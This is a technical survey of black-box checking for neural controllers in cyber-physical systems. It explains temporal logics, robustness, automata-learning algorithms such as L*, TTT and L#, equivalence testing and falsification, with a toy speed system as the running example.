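# Black-box checking and learning-based falsification of neural controllers

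## The testing problem and the notation it needs

Black-box checking tests a system without looking inside it. A learning algorithm runs the system on inputs it selects and builds a small automaton that reproduces the outputs seen so far. A model checker, which examines every possible run of an automaton, then searches for one that breaks a stated requirement. The tester tries the inputs from that run on the real system. If the real system also breaks the requirement, the tester has found a fault. If not, the automaton was wrong about that run, and the learning algorithm corrects it. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (Waga, 2020) applied the method to cyber-physical systems, which couple software to a physical process. A neural network that steers a car or holds a magnet in the air is part of such a system.

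### Neural controllers and closed loops

A neural controller is a neural network that maps observations to control actions. It works in a closed loop: the network's output acts on a physical process, the process changes state, and a measurement of the new state becomes the network's next input. ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition among tools for verifying and testing such systems, has a category for these loops. Its latest results appear in Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, where the loop has the form

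ẋ(t) = f(x(t), u(x, t)).

Here x is the state of the physical process, f is its law of motion, and u is the output of the network. In one benchmark, the network is a cruise controller that receives five numbers (the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed) and returns an acceleration command every 0.1 seconds. The car ahead brakes, and for the next five seconds the distance must stay at or above 10 plus 1.4 times the car's own speed. Whether this requirement is met depends on the whole trajectory, not on any single output, so the tester has to run the loop and cannot just query the network.

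Someone who has both the equations and the weights can try to prove the requirement. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the loop can reach from given starting states, and the proof succeeds if that set misses the unsafe region. The tools compute a set somewhat larger than necessary, and the excess can grow from step to step until the result is useless. The networks in the 2026 benchmarks are small. The cruise controller has five layers of 20 neurons, and a controller for a simple vehicle model has one hidden layer of 500. The starting sets are also small (the cruise benchmark lets the car's own speed vary between 30 and 30.2). Sasaki and colleagues say that the very large networks in many real applications remain beyond these methods. They also note that verifying a network even in isolation is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the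 worst case.

The lack of usable equations is probably a firmer reason than network size for treating a loop as a black box. Tools can handle larger networks as they improve, and CROWN-Reach, one of the four tools in the 2026 comparison, already analyzes the network on graphics processors, where it can scale to very large networks. But it still needs a mathematical model of the physical process. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, find that methods which propagate sets of states depend on highly accurate, deterministic models in particular formats, and have succeeded mostly in small simulated domains such as quadrotors and simplified cars. An industrial simulator may consist of block diagrams, lookup tables and compiled code, and a closed formula for f may not be available. Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga (2021), in *Efficient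 Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications*, state that formal verification is too resource-intensive for a large cyber-physical system and does not apply to a black box.

Waga notes that simulators of self-driving cars run in roughly real time, so one run takes at least several seconds. For some models, one run takes hours. Researchers therefore usually measure a black-box testing method by the number of simulations it needs.

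### The falsification problem

Write M for the system under test, here usually the controller together with a simulator of what it controls. M takes an input signal s, which is a sequence of real-valued inputs with one entry per time step, and returns an output signal M(s) of the same length. Write φ for the requirement and ⊨ for "satisfies". The falsification problem, as Waga states it, is then:

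Given M and φ, find an input signal s such that M(s) ⊭ φ.

The input signal comes from outside the loop. The tester does not choose the network's control actions, which are internal to M. The falsification category of the same competition (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*) includes a neural controller that levitates a magnet. The tester chooses the reference position, anywhere between 1 and 3, over 40 time units, and M returns the actual position. In other benchmarks the tester also chooses the starting state, and in one, where an aircraft must avoid the ground, that is the only choice.

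Verification checks whether every permitted input satisfies φ, and falsification checks whether any violates it. These questions are negations of each other, but falsification is far easier to work on because a search can succeed without covering the whole input space. It also needs fewer assumptions about the network and its surroundings.

An input signal that violates the requirement is a witness. One witness refutes the claim that the system always meets φ, provided the tester ran the right system, checked the right formula and stayed within the permitted inputs. These conditions have mattered in practice. In *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report*, Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2021) passed the witnesses submitted by competing tools to an independent checker for the first time. The checker confirmed most of the results. One of the failures came from a wrongly transcribed requirement and another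 from a copying mistake. A change of MATLAB version also shifted some values, but only by about one part in ten billion or less. In 2026 the checker rejected some inputs because a tool had rounded a throttle angle just under the permitted limit of 61.2 degrees to exactly 61.2 when writing it to a file.

The largest gap in 2021 concerned black-box checking. Waga's tool, FalCAuN, reported violations in 49 of 50 trials for one requirement on an automatic transmission with a conventional controller, but the checker confirmed none of them. Ernst and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the tool's discrete approximation of the system. Its witnesses came close to violating the requirement on the original model but did not violate it. They add that such near-misses often interest engineers anyway because they reveal a thin safety margin.

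Even a confirmed witness shows a violation only in the simulator. Numerical integration introduces errors, so the verification tool CORA rechecks a violating simulation with reachability analysis before counting it. Whether the physical machine would misbehave in the same way also depends on how accurate the model is.

A search that finds nothing gives no guarantee of correctness, as Manganaris and colleagues stress. The 2021 competition provides an example, again on the conventional transmission. The requirement was that speed stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds, and each tool could set the shape of its input signals. ARIsTEO found no violation in 50 trials with a limit of 300 simulations each. Breach found one in all 50 of its trials, using 11 simulations on average.

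### Mealy machines and a toy speed system

The automaton that black-box checking learns is a Mealy machine, a finite automaton that emits an output for each input it reads. Formally it has a finite set L of states, a start state l₀ in L, a finite input alphabet Σ, an output alphabet Γ, and a transition function

Δ : L × Σ → Γ × L,

which assigns to each state and input one output and one next state. The same input sequence therefore always produces the same outputs.

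The running example is a toy system whose state is a speed v, which starts at 0. Input a adds 30 to the speed, up to a cap of 90, and input b resets the speed to 0. The output is "over" if the new speed is at least 80 and "ok" otherwise.

| Current speed | After input a | After input b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | speed 30, ok | speed 0, ok |
| 30 | speed 60, ok | speed 0, ok |
| 60 | speed 90, over | speed 0, ok |
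| 90 | speed 90, over | speed 0, ok |

The requirement is that speed always stays below 80, which means the machine never outputs "over". In symbols this is □¬over, where □ means "always" and ¬ means "not". The shortest input sequence that violates it is aaa, which produces ok, ok, over. The other seven sequences of length three satisfy the requirement.

The table lists four speeds, but a tester who observes only the outputs cannot distinguish 60 from 90. From either speed, input a gives "over" and leads to 90, and input b gives "ok" and leads to 0. A Mealy machine with three states, using one state for both 60 and 90, therefore reproduces every output of the system. The speeds 0 and 30 need separate states because two a's in a row produce "over" from 30 but not from 0.

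A realistic control loop has real-valued states, usually infinitely many, so there may be no finite Mealy machine that matches it exactly. In that case, the learned machine is an approximation, and any violation found in it is a candidate to test on the real system.

### Linear temporal logic and safety properties

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for requirements on sequences of true-or-false observations. Its basic symbols are atomic propositions such as "over", each of which is true or false at every step. Waga and Shijubo and colleagues build formulas from them by the grammar

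ψ ::= ⊤ | p | ¬ψ | ψ ∨ ψ′ | Xψ | ψ U[i,j) ψ′.

The symbol ⊤ is the formula that is always true, p is an atomic proposition, and ∨ means "or". Xψ holds at a step if ψ holds at the next step. The "until" formula ψ U[i,j) ψ′ holds at step k if ψ′ holds at some step l with k+i ≤ l < k+j and ψ holds at every step from k to l. Textbook LTL omits the interval [i,j), and adding it does not make the logic more expressive.

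The remaining operators are abbreviations. "Eventually", ◇ψ, stands for ⊤ U ψ, and "always", □ψ, stands for ¬◇¬ψ: at no point does ψ fail. "And" (∧) and "implies" (→) come from ¬ and ∨ in the usual way. An operator without an interval covers all steps from the present onward. Manganaris and colleagues use the example of a robot in an office building that must never be in the conference room while the room is busy. In symbols:

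□(busy → ¬conference).

The definition of "until" above requires the left-hand formula to still hold at the step where the right-hand one becomes true, while the textbook definition requires it to hold only before that step. For example, "speed is below 80 until it is at least 80" is easy to satisfy under the textbook definition but impossible under this one, because speed would have to be both below 80 and at least 80 at the same step.

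For a Mealy machine M whose outputs determine which propositions are true, M ⊨ ψ means that every infinite output sequence of M satisfies ψ. LTL model checking decides whether M ⊨ ψ and, if not, returns a run that violates ψ.

Testers can run a system only for a finite time, so they need requirements whose violations show up in finite time, such as safety properties. Formally, ψ is a safety property if every infinite sequence that violates ψ has a finite prefix with no continuation that satisfies ψ. The toy requirement □¬over is a safety property because once "over" has appeared, no continuation can satisfy the requirement. "The robot eventually visits the break room", ◇break, is not a safety property, because however long the robot has stayed away, it might still go there. With a deadline, the requirement becomes "the robot visits the break room within the first ten steps", ◇[0,10) break,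 which is a safety property because ten steps without a visit violate it. Any formula whose intervals are all finite is also a safety property. Engineering requirements usually come with deadlines, so black-box checking can be restricted to safety properties and still cover most of them.

### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for stating requirements on real-valued signals over time, such as the speeds, pressures and positions that controllers deal with. Its atomic statements are inequalities such as v < c, where v is a signal and c is a constant. STL originally treated time as continuous, but black-box checking uses discrete-time STL, in which a signal is a sequence of values and the intervals count steps. The rest of the grammar is that of LTL. The transmission requirement from the 2021 competition, that speed stay below 120 for the first 20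 seconds, is □[0,20](v < 120) in the competition's notation, with the interval in seconds. The discrete version checks the speed only at the sampled instants and misses whatever happens between them. Khandait and colleagues give this as one reason why some of FalCAuN's reported violations still failed validation in 2026.

Besides a verdict of true or false, STL offers a number. The robustness of a formula measures by how much a signal satisfies it (positive values) or violates it (negative values). Write ρ(φ, w, k) for the robustness of φ on an infinite output signal w at step k, and v(k) for the value of v at that step. The basic rules are these:

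| Formula | Robustness at step k |
|---|---|
| v > c | v(k) − c |
| v < c | c − v(k) |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, w, k) |
| φ ∨ φ′ | the larger of ρ(φ, w, k) and ρ(φ′, w, k) |
| □[i,j) φ | the minimum of ρ(φ, w, l) over all l with k+i ≤ l < k+j |
| φ U[i,j) φ′ | the maximum, over all l with k+i ≤ l < k+j, of the smaller of ρ(φ′, w, l) and the minimum of ρ(φ, w, m) for m from k to l |

If the interval is infinite, infimum and supremum replace minimum and maximum. The rule for "always" follows from the rules for "eventually" and negation. "Eventually" takes the largest value over time, and negating both before and after it gives the smallest value instead.

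When the toy system receives the input a at every step, its speeds are 30, 60, 90, 90 and so on. The requirement is □(v < 80). The inequality v < 80 has robustness 80 − 30 = 50 at the first step, 80 − 60 = 20 at the second, and 80 − 90 = −10 from the third onward. The minimum is −10, so the run violates the requirement by 10 units of speed.

The formula (v < 80) U (v > 50) means "speed stays below 80 until it exceeds 50". To evaluate it on the same run, we consider each step at which the switch could happen and take the smaller of the right-hand side's value at that step and the left-hand side's lowest value so far. For a switch at the first step, the right-hand side is 30 − 50 = −20, which is the smaller value. At the second step, the right-hand side is 60 − 50 = 10 and the left-hand side has been at least 20, so the result is 10. From the third step on, the left-hand side has already dropped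 to −10, so the result is at most −10. The largest result is 10, which is positive, so the formula holds.

Waga proves that a signal satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. If the robustness is zero, the signal may do either. For example, at a speed of exactly 80, both v < 80 and v ≤ 80 have robustness zero, but the first is false and the second is true. If a signal ends before the formula has a definite value, its robustness must be given as an interval instead of a single number, as the discussion of continuous signals explains.

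The size of a robustness value needs more careful interpretation than its sign. Robustness has the units of the signals, so a formula that combines engine revolutions in the thousands with road speeds below 100 compares quantities on different scales, and one signal can mask the other. Distance hardly means anything for a gear number, and Ernst and colleagues found that some tools returned ±1 for the same gear requirements where others returned ±∞.

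Robustness can still guide a search when the plain verdict cannot. In two more runs of the toy system, one with input b forever and one with a, a and then b forever, the output is "ok" at every step, so the verdict is the same. Their robustness values for □(v < 80) are 80 and 20 respectively, and the second run is one input away from the witness aaa.

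## Learning an automaton from runs of a black box

In black-box checking, the learning algorithm does not have the table of speeds, from which the toy system's Mealy machine would be easy to draw. It can only reset the system, feed it a sequence of inputs and record the outputs. Vaandrager recounts in *Model Learning* (2017) that Edward Moore posed the problem of recovering an automaton in this way in 1956 and proved that it takes exponential effort.

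Dana Angluin made the problem tractable in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987) by adding a second source of information. Her algorithm, L*, uses two kinds of query. A membership query runs the system on an input sequence that the algorithm chooses. An equivalence query checks whether the current hypothesis, meaning the Mealy machine learned so far, gives the same outputs as the system on every input sequence. If it does not, the query returns a distinguishing input, which is a sequence on which the two differ. With both kinds of query, the number of queries L* needs grows only polynomially with the number of states.

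A tester can answer a membership query by resetting the system and running it on the queried input. No tester can answer an equivalence query exactly for a black box, so the tester instead searches for an input on which the system and the hypothesis automaton differ. This search, called an equivalence test, may miss such an input. The account of L* below assumes that both kinds of query are answered correctly.

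### The observation table

L* stores its results in an observation table. Each row corresponds to a prefix, an input sequence that brings the system from its start into some state. Each column corresponds to a suffix, an input sequence that the system receives next. The cell in row s and column e holds the system's last output when it runs on s followed by e. If two prefixes have different rows, they lead to different states, because some suffix produces different outputs after them. If their rows match, L* treats them as leading to the same state until a later observation distinguishes them.

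At first, the upper part of the table contains only the empty prefix, and the suffixes are the single inputs. The lower part contains each upper prefix extended by each input, and its rows show where the transitions go.

Before it builds a hypothesis, L* repairs the table until it meets two conditions:

- The table is closed if every row in the lower part also occurs in the upper part. A lower row that occurs nowhere above belongs to a state the algorithm has not listed yet, so L* moves that prefix up and adds its extensions below.
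- The table is consistent if any two upper prefixes with equal rows still have equal rows after the same input extends both. Suppose s and t have equal rows but sx and tx differ in column e. Then the suffix xe separates s from t, and L* adds it as a new column.

A closed and consistent table defines the hypothesis. Each distinct row in the upper part is a state, and the row of the empty prefix is the start state. From the row of s, input x produces the output in that row's column x and leads to the row of sx.

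### L* on the toy system

In the toy system, input a accelerates, input b resets the speed to 0, and "over" means the speed is at least 80. The first table takes six membership queries.

| Prefix | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | ok | ok |
| a | ok | ok |
| b | ok | ok |

All three rows are equal, so the table is closed and consistent, and the hypothesis has a single state that always outputs "ok". The shortest input that distinguishes the hypothesis from the system is aaa, on which the system outputs "ok", "ok", "over".

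Angluin's original algorithm adds the distinguishing input and all its prefixes to the upper part, here a, aa and aaa. The empty prefix and the prefix a still have equal rows in the old columns a and b. Appending a to each gives a and aa, whose rows differ in column a, with "ok" for a and "over" for aa. The table is therefore inconsistent, so L* adds the suffix aa, shown as the last column below.

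| Part | Prefix | a | b | aa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| upper | (empty) | ok | ok | ok |
| upper | a | ok | ok | over |
| upper | aa | over | ok | over |
| upper | aaa | over | ok | over |
| lower | b | ok | ok | ok |
| lower | ab | ok | ok | ok |
| lower | aab | ok | ok | ok |
| lower | aaab | ok | ok | ok |
| lower | aaaa | over | ok | over |

The upper part now has three distinct rows, and every lower row matches one of them. The prefixes aa and aaa have equal rows and stay equal after either input, so the table is also consistent. L* reads off this machine:

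| State | Speeds it stands for | After input a | After input b |
|---|---|---|---|
| row of (empty) | 0 | ok, to row of a | ok, to row of (empty) |
| row of a | 30 | ok, to row of aa | ok, to row of (empty) |
| row of aa | 60 and 90 | over, to row of aa | ok, to row of (empty) |

This is the exact three-state machine, and a second equivalence query would confirm it.

The table has 27 cells, but L* queries only 23 different sequences because some cells share a sequence. For instance, the run aaa fills both column aa of row a and column a of row aa. An implementation that keeps every output of a run, not just the last, could fill the whole table with as few as ten runs, since a run on aabaa also gives the outputs for aab and aaba. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) distinguishes membership queries that return only the last output from those that return every output. Simulators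 normally return the whole output signal, so the second kind is the natural choice for control loops.

### What TTT and L# change

L* wastes queries in two ways. It adds every prefix of a distinguishing input as a row, although equivalence tests often return long inputs of which only a small part matters. It also fills every cell of a new row, although the row is needed only to match the prefix with a state.

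In 1993, Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire removed the first kind of waste by adding one suffix of the distinguishing input instead of all its prefixes. Their method replaces longer and longer beginnings of the input with the prefix that the hypothesis considers equivalent, and looks for the point where the system's final output changes. In the toy system, aaa ends in "over". The one-state hypothesis treats the first a as equivalent to the empty prefix, so the method drops it, leaving aa, which ends in "ok". The suffix aa therefore shows that a and the empty prefix lead to different states. L* with this change also ends with three states and the columns a, b and aa, but its table has 7 rows instead of 9. For a distinguishing input of length m, a binary search finds the point of change in about log₂ m runs.

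A discrimination tree, which is a decision tree whose tests are suffixes, avoids the second kind of waste. A tree for the toy system could have aa at its root. If the last output after a prefix followed by aa is "ok", the prefix leads to the start state. If it is "over", the suffix a distinguishes between the other two states. Classifying the prefix b then takes one run, on baa, whereas the table has three cells to fill. In *The TTT Algorithm* (2014), Isberner, Howar and Steffen combined both ideas and stored their observations without redundancy. TTT also reorganizes the tree when a long distinguishing input has left overly long suffixes in it. Two of Vaandrager's students compared combinations of learning and testing algorithms on protocols, control software and circuits, and found that TTT used on average 3.9 times fewer input symbols than L*.

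L# ("L sharp") dispenses with both the table and the decision tree. Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues (2021), in *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness*, keep all runs in one observation tree, in which each node is an input sequence and each branch carries the output that the system gave. Two nodes are apart if the tree already holds a sequence to which they respond differently. The basis is a set of nodes that are pairwise apart, so each of them stands for a different state of the system. The frontier consists of the nodes one input beyond the basis. The algorithm applies four rules until none of them applies:

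1. If a frontier node is apart from every basis node, add it to the basis, because it is a new state.
2. If a basis node lacks a branch for some input, run the system on that input.
3. If a frontier node could still match two basis nodes, run it on a sequence that separates those two. Whatever the outputs are, they rule out at least one of the two.
4. If the basis has all its branches and no frontier node is a new state, build a hypothesis and compare it with the tree. If the two agree, pose an equivalence query.

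On the toy system, L# runs a and b, proposes the one-state machine and receives the counterexample aaa. The tree now holds the outputs ok, ok, over along one branch, which is enough to identify all three states without another run. The inputs aa produce ok, ok from the root but ok, over from node a. Node aa differs from both because it produces "over" on the first a. Two more runs (ab and aab) supply the missing transitions, and another four (baa, abaa, aabaa and aaaa) determine where the remaining transitions lead. In total, L# makes eight runs besides aaa.

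The difference in the number of queries the algorithms need grows with the size of the problem. Write n for the number of states, k for the number of inputs and m for the length of the longest distinguishing input. The original L* needs on the order of kn²m membership queries. In *Learning meets Verification*, Leucker explains this bound by the size of the table, which has about n columns. Each of the at most n equivalence queries adds up to m prefixes with k extensions each. TTT and L# both need on the order of kn² + n log m membership queries. For 4 inputs, 50 states and distinguishing inputs of length 100, these worst-case bounds, without their constant factors, are 1,000,000 for L* and about 10,300 for TTT and L#. Vaandrager and colleagues measured between kn and 4kn queries for L# on models of bank cards and the SSH, TCP and TLS protocols, the largest with 66 states. In the example,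 that would be 200 to 800 queries.

In 2017 Vaandrager called TTT the most efficient algorithm available. In *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026), Kruger, Junges and Rot describe L# as the state of the art. *Learnlib 10 Years Later* (2025) describes two newer algorithms, Lλ and TTTλ, that build on TTT's principle. Both are part of LearnLib, an open-source library for automata learning.

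The choice among the modern algorithms probably matters less than these bounds suggest. When Vaandrager and colleagues included the inputs used for equivalence tests, all the algorithms they compared had similar totals, because most of the inputs went to testing. They also cite a study of 202 industrial software components from ASML, a maker of lithography machines. Learning succeeded for 134 of them within the time limit, and the main obstacle was checking the hypotheses.

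### Equivalence tests that assume a bound on the states

No finite set of tests can establish that a hypothesis is correct if the system may have any number of states. For example, suppose a copy of the toy system has a hidden counter that makes it output "over" at its thousandth input, whatever the speed. This copy passes every test of 999 inputs. The standard solution is to assume that the system has at most r more states than the hypothesis. Under that assumption, a finite set of tests can be complete, meaning that any system that passes them all is equivalent to the hypothesis.

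The classical construction is the W-method. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, write its set of tests as

P · Σ^(≤ r+1) · W.

Each test has three parts. The first comes from P, which contains one access sequence for every state of the hypothesis. The second is any sequence of at most r + 1 inputs from the alphabet Σ. The third comes from W, a set of sequences that separates every pair of states in the hypothesis.

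The length r + 1 comes from the completeness proof. If the system agrees with the hypothesis on P followed by W, then the sequences in P reach as many different states of the system as the hypothesis has, and at most r states remain. Extending the sequences by one input at a time reaches at least one new state at each step until none are left, so every remaining state can be reached within r inputs of an access sequence. One more input tests each transition out of those states, and W checks which state it leads to.

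In the toy system, a tester who has the one-state hypothesis and assumes that the system has at most three states sets r = 2. P contains only the empty sequence, and W can be any non-empty set, such as one containing just a, because there are no pairs of states to separate. The method then gives 15 tests, all contained in eight runs of four inputs, and the run aaaa exposes the error at its third step. For the three-state hypothesis, P contains the empty sequence, a and aa. W needs only the sequence aa, which produces ok, ok from speed 0; ok, over from 30; and over, over from 60 or 90. If the tester knows that the system has at most three states (r = 0), the four runs baa, abaa, aabaa and aaaaa prove the hypothesis exact. Each additional state that the tester allows for doubles the number of runs, so r = 10 takes 4,096.

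The Wp-method refines the W-method by shortening the last part of the tests. A state identifier is a set of sequences that separates one given state from all the others, and it can be much smaller than W. After most middle parts, the Wp-method appends only the identifier of the state the hypothesis has reached. In the toy system, the input a identifies the state for speeds 60 and 90, because only that state outputs "over" on a. The Wp-method needs the same assumption about r and keeps the same middle part, which is what makes the test suite large.

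With k inputs there are k^(r+1) middle parts of full length. The table below gives this number for k = 4. Its last column assumes five seconds per simulation, in line with Waga's estimate for self-driving simulators.

| Extra states r | Middle parts, 4^(r+1) | Simulation time at 5 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 20 seconds |
| 2 | 64 | 5 minutes |
| 5 | 4,096 | 5.7 hours |
| 10 | 4,194,304 | 243 days |

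These figures are for a single access sequence and a single sequence in W. The full test set grows roughly with the number of states and the size of W, although overlaps between tests save some runs. Running several simulators in parallel shortens the time, as can saving a simulator's state to avoid repeating the access sequence. Vaandrager reports a 1.7-fold speedup from saving simulator states in one set of experiments, which is small compared with the fourfold increase for each additional state in the automaton.

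Real systems often allow smaller test sets. The 2024 paper by Kruger and colleagues uses the example of a coffee machine with four inputs, two of which never change the state in the current hypothesis. For r = 2 the W-method gives 112 tests, and leaving those two inputs out of the middle part of the tests reduces this to 12. The smaller set is complete only if the omitted inputs are irrelevant, which a tester cannot check on a black box. Their method therefore mixes several reduced sets and favours those that found distinguishing inputs earlier in the same learning process. This helped little on small and medium-sized models but made some large industrial ones learnable. Their 2026 paper deals with systems in which an error output is always followed by more errors, so a test can stop at the first one. A control loop has this property if, for example, the simulator halts at a collision and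 reports it from then on. Strong knowledge about which inputs lead to errors sped up learning by orders of magnitude, but Kruger and colleagues say that learning a complete model of a large real system still often takes more than a day.

This assumption may fail for control loops because their physical state is real-valued, and any number of extra states may be too few. The tests can still find errors in a hypothesis, but passing them all proves nothing about the loop beyond the inputs tested. In practice, testers rarely run the full set. LearnLib offers a randomized W-method that samples tests of the three-part form, and the experiments with L# used a similar random mode with r set to 10.

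### Random equivalence tests and their guarantee

A tester can also work without a bound on the number of states by drawing input sequences at random, a method Angluin (1988) analyzed in *Queries and Concept Learning*. The tester fixes a probability distribution over input sequences, draws a number of them independently, and compares the outputs of the system and the hypothesis on each. The first sequence on which the outputs differ serves as the distinguishing input. If there is none, the tester accepts the hypothesis.

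The guarantee has two parameters. The accuracy ε is the largest tolerable probability that a sequence drawn from the distribution is a distinguishing input. The confidence parameter δ is the largest tolerable probability that the whole procedure ends with a hypothesis worse than that. A hypothesis that meets such a guarantee is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. For the i-th equivalence test, *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) gives Angluin's number of samples as

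qᵢ = ⌈(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the hypothesis differs from the system on more than a fraction ε of the distribution. One sample then misses every difference with probability below 1 − ε, and q independent samples all miss with probability below (1 − ε)^q, which is at most e^(−εq). The formula makes this at most δ/2ⁱ. The sum of δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on never exceeds δ, so the guarantee covers all the equivalence tests together, however many there are.

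With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first test needs 100 × (2.996 + 0.693) runs, rounded up to 369, which take 31 minutes at the assumed five seconds each. Each further test needs about 69 more runs than the one before, and the tenth needs 993, or 1.4 hours. If the tester accepts the tenth hypothesis, that test runs in full, while the nine earlier ones stopped as soon as they found a difference. The ten tests therefore take between 1.4 and 9.5 hours in total, not counting membership queries. Tightening ε to 0.001 raises the tenth test alone to almost 14 hours.

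Larger systems need more hypotheses, and each new hypothesis needs a longer test. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) adds up the samples for a related algorithm, in which the number of states plus the number of output classes limits the number of equivalence queries. The total number of samples grows with the square of that sum. This is still much slower than the exponential growth of the W-method, and the formula does not include the number of inputs k.

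This guarantee is weaker because it holds only for the distribution from which the tester drew the samples. Vaandrager calls the result elegant but unrealistic for systems that react to an environment, since the environment chooses the inputs and may change. The objection is even stronger for falsification, where the tester is looking for an unusual input that breaks the requirement, and such an input may have almost no probability under the sampling distribution.

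In a slower version of the toy system, for example, input a adds 4 to the speed instead of 30, and everything else stays the same. The output is now "over" only after at least 20 a's in a row, and the machine has 20 distinguishable states. Every run without such a series outputs "ok" throughout, so L* again starts with the one-state hypothesis. If the tester draws sequences of 20 inputs uniformly, exactly one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences is a distinguishing input. The 369 runs of the first test have a 0.035 percent chance of finding it, so the tester very likely accepts a hypothesis in which the speed never reaches 80. The PAC guarantee still holds, because the hypothesis is wrong on only about one sequence in a million, far below ε. Finding the sequence would take a million runs on average, or 61 days at five seconds each. Sequences of 100 inputs improve the odds to about 1 in 25,600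 per run, but each run takes longer.

In the worst case, exact learning can require exponentially many queries, however they are chosen. Angluin shows that an adversary can force any exact method to make 2ⁿ − 1 queries to identify a secret binary string of length n, even if the method combines membership and equivalence queries, because each wrong guess rules out only one string. A system that outputs "ok" until it receives the right input sequence, like a combination lock, presents the same problem.

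A control loop usually outputs more information than that. Suppose the slow toy system had a third output, "fast", for new speeds from 40 up to 79. A random sequence of ten inputs produces "fast" with probability 1 in 1,024. The learning algorithm can then build a hypothesis with ten states, where nine a's lead to the fastest state. A test that starts from this state needs eleven more a's to produce "over", and random inputs supply them with probability 1 in 2,048. Two searches of one or two thousand runs each can thus replace one search of a million runs, provided the tester starts enough tests from the fastest known state. The W-method has the same advantage because its tests begin with access sequences, whereas plain uniform sampling starts from rest every time. If the system output its actual speed, the tester could also prefer inputs that bring it closer to the limit, as equivalence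 tests guided by robustness do.

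## How black-box checking alternates learning, model checking and testing

Automata learning by itself uses most of its runs to check whether the hypothesis matches the system on every input. A tester with a single requirement does not need such a complete check, so *Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) uses the requirement to choose some of the inputs. One intended use was acceptance testing, in which a customer checks a product without seeing its design. Peled and colleagues consider it wasteful to learn the whole automaton before model-checking it, because if the requirement is that an error signal never occurs, the tester can stop at the first error signal.

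### The 1999 procedure

The procedure assumes a deterministic system, which always gives the same outputs for the same inputs. *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (2023) states the same condition before extending the method to random systems. The tester must know the input alphabet and an upper bound N on the number of system states, and must be able to reset the system to its start state. The requirement is represented by an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate it. Standard algorithms translate an LTL formula into such an automaton.

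The tester then proceeds as follows:

1. Run L* until it produces a hypothesis.
2. Search the hypothesis for a run that violates the requirement.
3. If there is one, feed its inputs to the system. If the system gives the outputs that the hypothesis predicts, report a violation and stop. Otherwise pass the inputs to the learner as a distinguishing input and return to step 1.
4. If the hypothesis satisfies the requirement, test it for equivalence with the W-method. Assume first that the system has no more states than the hypothesis, then one more, and so on up to N. If a test exposes a difference, pass it to the learner and return to step 1. If every test passes, report that the system satisfies the requirement.

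The procedure always ends, because each refinement adds at least one state and no hypothesis can have more than N.

Step 2 needs no runs of the system. Suppose the learner has already found the exact three-state machine for the toy system. A new requirement arrives: never "over" twice in a row, or □(over → X¬over). The automaton for its violations also has three states. It starts in "last output ok", moves to "last output over" when an "over" appears, and enters "violated" if another "over" follows immediately. The model checker runs both automata side by side and explores the pairs of states they can reach, of which there are at most nine:

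| Inputs so far | State of the hypothesis | State of the violation automaton |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | speed 0 | last output ok |
| a | speed 30 | last output ok |
| aa | speed 60 or 90 | last output ok |
| aaa | speed 60 or 90 | last output over |
| aaaa | speed 60 or 90 | violated |

If the search tries short paths first, it returns the witness aaaa. Running aaaa on the system gives ok, ok, over, over, which confirms the violation. An implementation that stores its runs can skip this one, since the learner already ran aaaa while building the three-state machine.

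The original requirement, □¬over, is the opposite case. L*'s first hypothesis satisfies it because it always outputs "ok", so the equivalence test must find the input aaa. The 1999 procedure uses that run only to correct the hypothesis. The learner then builds the three-state machine, the model checker returns aaa, and the tester replays it.

But the run aaa already violated the requirement when the equivalence test executed it. In *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) therefore add a runtime monitor that checks every run of the system against the requirement, whether the run comes from the learner or the equivalence test. With the monitor, the L# algorithm would need two membership queries instead of eight on the toy system.

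### Why a spurious witness is still useful

If the system does not reproduce a witness, the witness is spurious because only the hypothesis violates the requirement on that input. The system and the hypothesis produce different outputs on it, so the tester has found a distinguishing input with a single run, which would otherwise have taken an equivalence test.

If the requirement is that the third of three a's in a row always produces "over", the toy system satisfies it but the one-state hypothesis does not. The model checker returns aaa with the predicted outputs ok, ok, ok, but the system outputs ok, ok, over. This is the distinguishing input from which L* builds the three-state machine, and finding it required no equivalence test.

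Model checking can find the right input sequence much faster than random testing. In the slower version of the toy system, "over" appears only after 20 a's in a row, and random sequences of 20 inputs need about a million runs to find this. If the requirement is that the twentieth a in a row produces "over", the model checker returns the sequence of 20 a's immediately.

This only works if the hypothesis violates the requirement. With □¬over, the one-state hypothesis of the slow system satisfies the requirement, and the tester again needs a million random runs. In many falsification problems, the requirement likewise forbids something that has not yet occurred in any run, so a hypothesis built from those runs satisfies it. Finding a violation then depends mainly on the equivalence test.

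Spurious witnesses also affect the choice of learning algorithm. In ordinary automata learning, an algorithm that proposes many intermediate hypotheses needs many equivalence tests. In black-box checking, the model checker can search each new hypothesis for a violation, and a single run of the system may be enough to reject a bad hypothesis. Incremental algorithms such as TTT therefore suit black-box checking, because they propose a new hypothesis after few queries. LBTest, a tool for learning-based testing, also uses an incremental algorithm.

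### Cost, and when "no violation" is a proof

The smallest automaton equivalent to the system has n states, the system has k inputs, and the violation automaton has v states. Peled and colleagues use a combination lock with N states to prove that every deterministic strategy needs on the order of k^(N−1) steps in the worst case. Only one sequence of N − 1 inputs leads to the lock's fault, so the tester may have to try every sequence of that length.

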